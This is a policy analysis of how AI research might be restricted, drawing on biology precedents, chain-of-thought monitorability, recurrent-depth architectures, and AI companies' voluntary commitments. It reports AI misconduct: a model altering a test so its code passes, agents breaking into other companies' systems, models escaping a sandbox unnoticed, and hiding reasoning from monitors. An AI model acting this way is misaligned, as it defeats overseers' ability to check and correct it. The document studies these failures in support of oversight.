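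Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) studied stigma directly in *Forbidden Knowledge*, interviewing 41 American academics about research they considered off limits. The interviewees most often said they were constrained by the anticipation of punishment, and they learned what to avoid from stories about colleagues whose careers had suffered. About half felt constrained by formal rules and more than half by unspoken ones, according to CBS News' *Scientific Method*.

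Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied how researchers responded to a public controversy. In 2003 members of Congress attacked a set of NIH grants, mostly for research on sex and drug use. NIH defended the grants and none lost its funding. Three years later, 51% of the 82 researchers who answered a survey said they now removed "red flag" words from their applications. On another question, 17% said they had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and 7% said they had reframed their work to make it less sensitive. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one wrote. Only half of those invited replied, so the percentages are rough.

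Disapproval therefore stopped some research without any rule, and many researchers learned to describe the same research differently. A regulator who looked for forbidden AI projects by their titles would soon find very few. Disapproval can also distort how much experts appear to agree. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* reports a survey of 470 professors in which those most confident that a taboo conclusion was true also censored themselves the most. An expert survey taken before a restriction may miss the people most likely to break it.

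Lawyers raise a different objection, that legislatures are bad at forbidding research. After Dolly, legislators in at least 26 American states introduced bills against human cloning, which defined it in at least 14 ways. A definition proposed in five states did not cover the method that produced Dolly and appeared to outlaw identical twins. Bad rules can also last. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals at any dose, and it did not correct the law until 1996, decades after scientists had found the standard unworkable. Those who make this objection prefer codes of conduct, voluntary standards and limits on publication, except where the danger is extreme.

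The examples support having specialists draft the definition and setting a date to revise it. They give weaker support for avoiding law, since an Act of Parliament has the highest score in the table and a consensus statement has one of the lowest. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, rejects the choice between strict law and leaving scientists alone, and argues that training and research culture also influence what people build. Culture does seem to have helped in 1974. But Sundaram also notes that Asilomar's organisers left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. The Soviet programme soon broke the rules on biological warfare, and Martin Cline's experiment broke those on gene therapy.

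### What makes AI easier to restrict

AI has an advantage over most of biology because a regulator would have fewer organizations to oversee. Only about ten companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, train models at or near the frontier, whereas many IVF laboratories around the world could attempt a gene-edited pregnancy.

Those companies also depend on scarce chips for pre-training. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced of them. Synthetic DNA, by contrast, has hundreds of suppliers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, several of which propose controlling chips as governments control uranium and plutonium. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much power and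 cooling.

Chip controls are less effective against distillation and post-training. They also show only how much computing power a company has, so an inspector could count every chip in a building and still not know whether the model running on them reasoned in readable text.

### What makes AI harder to restrict

The rewards are larger than in any of the biology cases. The leading developers take in tens of billions of dollars a year, roughly a thousand times the $30 million that Preventive raised for embryo editing. Their customers already pay for the previous model and want a better one. In the table, every restriction that scored 0 for gain was eventually evaded or worked around.

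Company research is also more secret than academic biology. A molecular biologist in 1974 had to publish a forbidden experiment to gain anything from it, but a company can profit from a training method it never describes. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for about seven months outsiders could not examine a model more capable than any on the market.

AI models are also much easier to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who stole the weights would need only a server with a few powerful chips to run the model, whereas someone who stole He Jiankui's protocol would still have needed an embryologist, a clinic and willing parents.

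Even without theft, open-weight models trail the best closed models by only months. If the gap is six months and a law stops only the leading companies, the forbidden capability would arrive about six months later than it otherwise would have, or somewhat later still if the followers had relied on distilling the leaders' models. Anyone could then download a model with that capability. The law would have to bind the followers as well to achieve more than a short delay.

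Rivalry between states affects all of this. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and officials in both countries treat AI as a source of national power. The closest biological precedent is the Soviet programme, which grew partly because generals believed the Americans were ahead. Hatz describes a nuclear precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. According to one account in the review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. A treaty that froze AI while one country led would invite the same objection the Soviet Union made to the Baruch Plan.

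Hatz's review also covers work on keeping dangerous knowledge secret. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to withhold research on nuclear fission before anyone had built a bomb. Grace judged in an earlier study that his success was limited or ambiguous. Soviet spies later got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even if the leading AI team had security as tight as the Manhattan Project's, rivals would stay close behind, leaving the leader little time to spend on safety.

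### Whether the comparison misleads

According to Hatz's summary, critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its risks. Most of these objections are weaker against a comparison with biology, which is also civilian, useful and difficult to inspect. A more serious objection to the biology comparison is that the restrictions applied to side branches of research. Molecular biology could flourish without cloned babies, and flu researchers had plenty of other work to do during a one-year pause. A ban on more capable AI would forbid an industry's main product, and none of the ten cases involved a restriction like that. Even under the 14-day limit, which scored 11, embryologists were unable to study a few weeks of development but could continue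 the rest of their work.

I think this objection is right about the broadest proposals but wrong about the narrower ones. Under a narrow restriction, developers could give up one architecture and still sell better models built another way, provided the alternative was not much worse. The restriction would then affect only a side branch of their work, as in the biology cases, so those cases would be relevant. Broad and narrow proposals should score differently on gain and lawful route, so a drafter can use those scores to check each proposal.

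Hatz replies more broadly that a comparison can be useful even when its subjects are quite different. It can supply concepts, make ambitious proposals possible to discuss, and give reasons to avoid policies that have failed before. On that view, biology's failures are a better guide to AI than its successes. Publicly funded scientists with modest rewards at stake kept a pause for seven months, which doesn't mean that companies with billions at stake would. But a committee that met every three months was already too slow for a few university laboratories racing to clone insulin, and it would fall further behind companies that release new models several times a year.

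## Restricting an architecture: models that reason without readable text

When a leading AI model works on a hard problem, it writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. The developer can read that text or have another model read it. Some safety researchers want developers to promise not to build models that do most of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of text. This is one of the narrower restrictions under discussion.

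### What overseers learn from written reasoning

A model sometimes writes plainly in its chain of thought that it is about to misbehave. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a model that had to make some software work. It wrote that it would "fudge" a test, then altered the test so that the existing code would pass. Someone who saw only the passing test could easily have missed the change.

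The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, defines a system's monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what the system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The size of the benefit varies. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, the rate at which monitors caught OpenAI's GPT-5 at forbidden side tasks rose by more than 50 percentage points when they could read its reasoning. The gain was much smaller for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, or because the monitors already caught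 it most of the time.

After an incident, the text also helps people work out what happened. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, said that outside investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Written reasoning is an incomplete record, because a model can compute things it never writes down.

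### Why a model has to write things down

A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the result of the one before. After the last layer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and starts again at the first layer with the longer text.

Layers can also use what the model computed for earlier tokens, so information moves forwards along the text and upwards through the stack, but not back down. A result from layer 60 can reach layer 1 only if the model writes a token and reads it on the next pass. The model can do an enormous number of calculations in parallel during one pass, but if each calculation needs the result of the one before, it can do only about 60 in a row and has to write tokens to continue the sequence.

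Recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, relaxes this limit by sending the numbers through part of the stack several times. If the model runs a block of 20 layers 8 times and the other 40 layers once, it performs 40 + (20 × 8) = 200 steps in a row before producing a word, compared with 60 without the loop. The loop adds no weights. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this makes the technique commercially attractive, since a company can get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

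In full latent reasoning, the model feeds the numbers from its last layer directly back into its first instead of writing a token, and it can repeat this many times before it writes anything. The table compares the three designs over 1,000 passes.

| Design with 60 layers | Steps in a row over 1,000 passes | Longest run of steps with no readable word |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens | 60,000 | 60 |
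| Model with a 20-layer block run 8 times, writing 1,000 tokens | 200,000 | 200 |
| Latent-reasoning model that writes nothing until the end | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The first and last models do the same amount of sequential work, but overseers of the last one would see only the answer.

### Measuring how long a model can reason unseen

Counting layers works in a simple example, but engineers disagree about what counts as a layer, and a developer could combine two into one. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind propose a stricter measure, which breaks a model's computation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of these operations between one readable point and the next, in the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that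 computes the same thing as the model.

Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. In one of the paper's examples, a network with two hidden layers of four units each has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer contributes 2, the second 4 and the output 3.

The shallowest possible circuit for a real model usually cannot be found, so the researchers calculate upper bounds on its depth. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest, at the longest inputs each accepts. Input length has little effect in this design, and doubling it adds only 20 to the largest model's depth. In a latent-reasoning model, by contrast, depth grows in proportion to the number of unwritten reasoning steps.

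The result depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to whoever uses the measure. They suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at a given point, or whether training pushed the model to produce something like human writing there.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) presents Redwood Research's version of the measure, which specifies in advance which points in a model's computation count as readable. A point counts if the model first learned to produce ordinary human material there, such as text or code, and the developer has neither added tokens with newly invented meanings nor turned the tokens into a code for some other kind of data. Without that last condition, a company could convert a model's internal numbers into a string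 of words and call it text.

Redwood Research estimates that each layer of an ordinary transformer adds a depth of roughly 4 × log₂(width) + log₂(text length) + 17, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. For a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 52 + 17 + 17 = 86. Sixty layers give a depth of 5,160, and the looped model's 200 steps give 17,200. By Redwood's count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, so the loop would take a fairly ordinary model past the deepest of them.

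Anyone who knows the design and the training plan can calculate this number before training starts. But Redwood thinks it overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, because of some long but trivial calculations. It also fails to distinguish deeply recurrent models that send one another text from those that send one another raw numbers.

### A recommendation that bound nobody

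In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), which called for more research and investment in monitoring. Because monitorability "may be fragile", the paper recommended that frontier developers consider how their decisions would affect it. It did not commit any company to anything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of its authors, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

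On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Astra, used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person who knew about the model's development. The Information added that the effect on Astra was not necessarily serious, but that people inside OpenAI worried about what would happen if developers pushed the technique further. It also noted that the joint paper of 2025 had cited research on a similar technique. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects the details and the reactions.

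Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". His main fear was that OpenAI would keep adding loops until the model reasoned almost entirely in internal numbers. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports a similar concern from Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive. He did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he thought OpenAI could now choose to make its successors that way.

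Pachocki replied about four hours after the story broke. He wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. Some critics were relieved. One of them, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the clarification great news.

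A factor of two is well below the increase in the example, where looping makes the model more than three times as deep. Even so, Redwood estimates that doubling a model's depth by looping would equal years of growth at the usual pace. Outsiders also cannot turn Pachocki's ratio into a number, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design.

### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI released Astra two days after the report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The main reason is that Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, most of the gap disappeared, though in a few tests Astra's reasoning still revealed less about why it acted as it did.

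Astra also has more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI asked its models to solve problems while following an instruction about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. In March, OpenAI had called low scores on such tests good news, because a model that cannot control its reasoning text probably cannot hide much in it.

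UK AISI tested how well Astra does mathematics without written working. Astra could solve about half of the competition problems rated at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of this comes from recurrent depth. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper and now works at OpenAI, attributes the decline to a jump in the model's intelligence, not to its architecture or any direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Redwood thinks the public evidence is also consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that general progress alone would have taken Astra to between 5 and 9 minutes on the mathematics test, and treats the rest as unexplained. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka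 cautions that looping is an old technique and that nobody has publicly confirmed it as the cause, according to Sify, an Indian technology site.

### Whether OpenAI broke a norm

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exist in the AI industry". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the technique "playing with fire" and said it put at risk a taboo that OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to establish.

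But they did not agree on what the taboo covered. Hashim reports that some people thought any step that might weaken monitorability, however small, violated it. Korbak thought it covered much less. He wrote that the day a frontier laboratory trained a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model would be "one of the darkest in the current AI era", but that this was not that day. He wanted the laboratories to commit jointly to never training such a model, which implies that no such commitment existed yet.

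A developer could follow the 2025 recommendation by considering monitorability and then deciding to accept some loss of it, which is roughly what OpenAI says it did. There was therefore no restriction for OpenAI to loosen. The recommendation was even weaker than the 2015 statement on germline editing, which at least described clinical use as irresponsible until certain conditions were met.

The taboo may still have had an effect. *Astra is hard to monitor* concludes that OpenAI used far less recurrence than it could have, partly to protect the chain of thought. Without the taboo, Pachocki might not have felt the need to explain himself within hours. A shared expectation can influence a company that has promised nothing, but it is unreliable when only the company can see how far it has gone. Outsiders found out through a journalist, as they did with He Jiankui and Martin Cline.

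OpenAI has since also promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that its models are safe. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that the company did not explain how it might define the limit.

### Banning the architecture

The simplest rule would forbid developers from training a frontier model whose opaque serial depth exceeds a set limit. A ban on loops would be a poor substitute because it would forbid a 60-layer stack that runs twice but allow an ordinary 120-layer stack, which has about the same depth and can do the same amount of unwritten reasoning.

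A depth limit applies before the company has paid for training. An engineer can then object to a design document instead of having to ask colleagues to throw away a finished product.

The main weakness of Redwood's measure is that it covers only one of the ways reasoning can become unreadable. Training can make the text terse or misleading without adding depth, and the measure deliberately ignores ordinary post-training. Models might also exchange internal numbers with each other or store them as memories. Redwood's definition counts long chains of such exchanges, but some kinds of sharing would add little depth. A company could also train a deep model, use its outputs to train a shallow one (distillation), and sell the shallow model, which had inherited some of the deep model's faults. Redwood therefore suggests that companies disclose any use of deep models in distillation.

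Drafters would also have to decide how to treat small experimental models, which pose the same problem as precursor work on mirror life. Banning them would prevent researchers from learning how to read latent reasoning. Delaney and colleagues want outside researchers to work on this in case efforts to preserve today's architectures fail.

### Requiring a level of readability

A second kind of rule would let developers choose any architecture but require them to show that overseers can still follow what the model is doing. In one version, the developer tries hard to get the model to carry out sabotage in a test environment without a monitor noticing. The developer may use the model only if the monitor catches the sabotage. The monitor could use any tool that works, including methods for reading the model's internal numbers directly.

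This rule fits the restriction's purpose better. It would apply to a shallow model whose text had become useless and permit a deep model that people had learned to interpret. But the result depends on how hard the testers try, and people will argue about that after the model exists, when the company most wants to release it. A company that failed would be tempted to patch the model or improve the monitor slightly and test again, because retraining with another architecture would cost so much. The tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour somebody thought to include.

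Scores can also be misleading. When OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable, monitors reading its reasoning caught less of its cheating, but telling it to be more monitorable did not help them catch more. OpenAI also concluded that it would probably not reliably catch Astra if it secretly and deliberately did badly on a test.

A readability requirement could make the problem worse if developers met it by training models to write reasoning that looks good. A model might learn to leave the evidence out of its reasoning while continuing to misbehave, and an inspector who read only the text would think it had improved. Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained on its models' chains of thought, and suggests that this may be why earlier Claude models had much more control over their reasoning text than OpenAI's did.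 The essay quotes OpenAI as looking for training methods that encourage monitorability "without incentivizing obfuscation". A drafter could reasonably ban direct penalties on written reasoning.

### Requiring disclosure

A third option is to make companies report what they build without forbidding any of it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the story about Astra, calls for companies to report the depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Companies would also share evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts check it and run their own tests. Each company would publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

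Outside experts might not need to see the designs. Redwood thinks interviews with employees could be enough, if staff also had a way to report false statements to them. Evaluators working inside the company could do the checking instead. Redwood also suggests reporting depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated the same way. Anyone could then check the comparison figure, which they cannot do with GPT-4.

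Part of this has already begun in Europe. The Next Web reports that the EU's code of practice makes the monitorability reports requested in the 2025 paper a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models.

Disclosure would still let a company build a latent-reasoning model and report it honestly, but it would make it harder for a false rumour to start a race. In September developers elsewhere had to guess from an anonymous leak and a social media post whether OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning. The policy analyst Dean Ball compared the argument that followed to disputing a public company's finances online instead of reading its audited accounts. Pachocki himself has called for widely mandated safety standards, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

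How much more than disclosure is needed depends on how much it costs a developer to keep its models monitorable, which Delaney and colleagues call the "monitorability tax". Suppose latent reasoning made a model 20% cheaper to run. A company that spent $10 billion a year running its models would give up $2 billion a year by keeping them readable. It might do so if its rivals did the same, but a voluntary promise that nobody could check probably wouldn't be enough. If the saving were only 1%, the benefits of reading the model's reasoning might well make up for it. No public estimate settles which figure is closer to the truth.

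### Whether a ban would still protect readable reasoning

An architecture ban is based on the assumption that models of limited depth have to write down their reasoning on hard tasks. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

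凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that, without written working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems of 6 minutes at most. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate analysis using a wider range of tasks, puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

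If recurrent depth caused most of that jump, a depth limit would have prevented it. Pachocki points to another cause. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes him as writing that as pre-training improves, models become much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all. A better pre-trained model can apparently do more with the same number of steps, perhaps because it recognises patterns that a weaker model has to work out. Developers would keep improving pre-training under an architecture ban, so the amount of reasoning they could read would probably keep shrinking. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation because it draws attention away from the company's design choice. But it also implies that the problem is harder to fix, which is awkward for the company to admit.

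Watching what models do only partly substitutes for reading their reasoning. UK AISI had models try to leave a restricted test environment while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards off and excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions. The institute has no figures on how often models behave like this in ordinary use.

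Long reasoning still appears to need text. OpenAI asked Astra to covertly solve hard mathematics problems, each requiring at least 1,000 tokens of output, while doing other work. A monitor that could read everything always noticed. UK AISI similarly found that models could follow instructions to leave certain content out of short reasoning, but had trouble keeping it out over tens of thousands of words. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a harmful task may not need much incriminating reasoning, so OpenAI's result does not establish a limit on what a model could do undetected.

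An architecture ban would therefore protect monitoring of long reasoning better than monitoring of short reasoning. It would block the jump from 60 unseen steps to 60,000, a change that could make monitoring the text almost useless within one generation of models, but it would do little about gradual improvement in what a model can do in 60 steps. Like the 14-day limit, a fixed depth is a proxy for what the rule is meant to limit, and that can change while the number stays the same. A sensible rule would combine a depth limit with regular tests of what models can do without writing, and would set a date for revising the limit.

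### Scoring the proposal

The scores below compare a depth limit for frontier models with a readability requirement, as of December 2026. They omit disclosure because it does not prohibit building anything.

| Condition | Depth limit | Readability requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable line | 2 | 1 |
| Little to gain by crossing it | 1 | 0 |
| Few able actors | 2 | 2 |
| A body with a hold over them | 0 | 0 |
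| Breaches that come to light | 1 | 1 |
| A lawful route for related work | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 6 |

The depth limit scores 2 for having a checkable line because a model's design determines its depth, provided the rule uses a fixed definition of readable text. A rule that only banned "neuralese" would score 0. The readability requirement scores 1 because tests produce scores, but people have to judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

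The depth limit gets 1 for gain because looping offers better performance for the money, but developers also benefit from being able to read their models' reasoning. The readability requirement gets 0 because a company that fails the test has already paid for the model and stands to lose the revenue from it. Both rules get 2 for few actors, because few companies train models near the frontier, and 2 for the lawful route, because all of those companies could keep improving ordinary transformers. Both get 1 for exposure because employees do talk to journalists, but a company might keep an internal model secret for a long time.

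The total of 8 matches the scores for the cloning bans and the bird flu pause, which people kept. But it includes a 0 for hold, because no regulator can currently stop a developer from training a deeper model. In the biology table, only the germline editing consensus and the Biological Weapons Convention in the Soviet Union scored 0 for hold, and scientists or governments evaded both. A law in either the United States or China that set a depth limit and required independently checked reports could raise hold to 1 and exposure to 2, for a total of 10.

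The depth limit's score for gain would instead fall to 0 if a company found that latent reasoning made its models much better or much cheaper. Other companies would then have a strong reason to follow. The limit would be easiest to agree on before that happens, while OpenAI puts the depth of its own models within a factor of two of GPT-4's and would give up little by accepting a limit at that level.

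## Limits that AI companies set themselves: past promises and self-improving AI

No regulator can yet stop a developer from training a model whose reasoning is hidden, so such a limit depends on developers keeping their word. AI companies have been promising not to build certain kinds of systems since at least 2018. In the autumn of 2026, several of them began discussing limits on recursive self-improvement. Their record on earlier promises is the best guide to whether they would keep these limits.

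### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and nine more joined over the following year. Their promises included testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Most of the commitments were to take some action rather than to refrain from building something, but researchers have tried to measure whether the companies kept them.

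*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies on a detailed rubric, using only information they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero.

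A score of zero may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work without disclosing it, as a security team might for good reasons. Outsiders can't tell which. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, and their wording was often too vague to determine what would count as keeping them. OpenAI's 83% therefore measures visible effort, not the share of its promises that it kept.

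### Thresholds promised in Seoul

The commitments that 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closer to a restriction. Each company promised that, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, it would publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below that level. Four more companies signed later.

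The testing group METR counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. Some signatories publicly failed to do the easy part of what they had promised, which was to publish a policy on time, and faced no penalty. The hard part, following the policy, is almost impossible to check because each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has reached it.

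### Two promises that companies withdrew

In June 2018, after thousands of employees objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. The company deleted the list in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and a colleague wrote that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

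Anthropic withdrew a promise much closer to the restrictions now under discussion. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had the necessary safeguards. *The Voluntary Brake*, an essay on the policy's history, says that version 3.0 of 24 February 2026 kept a system of safety governance but moved away from this unilateral commitment to stop. Anthropic had already loosened a detail of the policy in May 2025. Shortly before a stricter security standard took effect, it narrowed the group of insiders its security had to withstand.

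Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. That June, the company repeated the argument. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports Anthropic's view that pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

That is a serious argument, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026, its models were much closer to the dangerous capabilities, so keeping a promise to stop might soon have required a large sacrifice. British embryologists similarly started asking for a longer limit once they could grow embryos to day 14. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in its 2025 safety framework, to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

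### Virus data left out of genome models

Biologists who build AI have also set themselves a limit. A genome model learns from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and it can predict the effects of a mutation or propose new sequences. When the Arc Institute in California and its partners trained Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025, they left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. As they intended, the model performs poorly on those viruses.

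The developers kept this promise, and outsiders can check that they did because the training data are public. They also gave up little by keeping it, since most of their users study bacteria or human genes. But they published the model's weights, so others with the right data and skills can continue the training, and the promise doesn't bind them.

| Promise | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
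| White House commitments, 2023 | Scores from 13% to 83% on public evidence | Partly kept; the rest unknown |
| Seoul: publish risk thresholds | Twelve of 20 companies had done so in 2025 | Kept by most signatories |
| Seoul: build nothing above them | Companies judge themselves | Unknown |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | Google deleted it in 2025 | Eroded |
| Anthropic's hard stop, 2023 | Anthropic replaced it in 2026 | Eroded |
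| Evo 2's missing virus data, 2025 | The makers left the data out, but others can add them | Kept by its makers |

None of the entries is a known case of a company secretly breaking its promise. This is weak evidence that none did, because hardly anyone was in a position to find out. But a company that can quickly rewrite its promise also has little need to break it in secret.

### The September essay

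By the summer of 2026, AI was doing much of the work of building AI. The Next Web reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued in a report that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

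In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of rushing recklessly to build self-improving systems. The Straits Times' report on his resignation, *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), noted that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to halt.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based his argument on two developments that summer. Progress had sped up sharply, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

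He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He believed an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every frontier developer, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

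The heads of three rival companies responded favorably to the essay within hours, though none had yet given anything up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at half past twelve that developers needed to "pace the frontier", and Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

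### People with badges

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which is to host embedded evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes an embedded evaluator as someone who works for an outside organisation but has roughly the access of an employee, including an office, a badge and a company laptop. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models and the finished models themselves. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

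Letting outsiders read a company's internal records could make its commitments easier to assess than those of 2023, because they wouldn't have to guess from its blog posts. In October Anthropic agreed to have METR assess its models and practices, and in November METR reported that AI help had made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, a figure few outsiders could have produced a year earlier.

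Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that this comparison leaves out the government's power to impose serious penalties, which is why bank supervisors matter. METR can find and report a problem, but it cannot fine Anthropic or stop a training run. Embedded evaluators make breaches more likely to be discovered, but the company remains as free to commit them as before.

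### OpenAI's pauses and the White House Accord

Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had begun a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good results. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

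These were short pauses to fix something that had gone wrong, and each company decided for itself when to resume, as the flu researchers had in 2013. The pauses are evidence that a frontier developer can halt its most valuable work for eleven days and survive, but they are weak evidence about whether it would halt for six months if nothing had gone wrong.

On 29 September, during that second pause, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control over frontier models: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to which the other three report.

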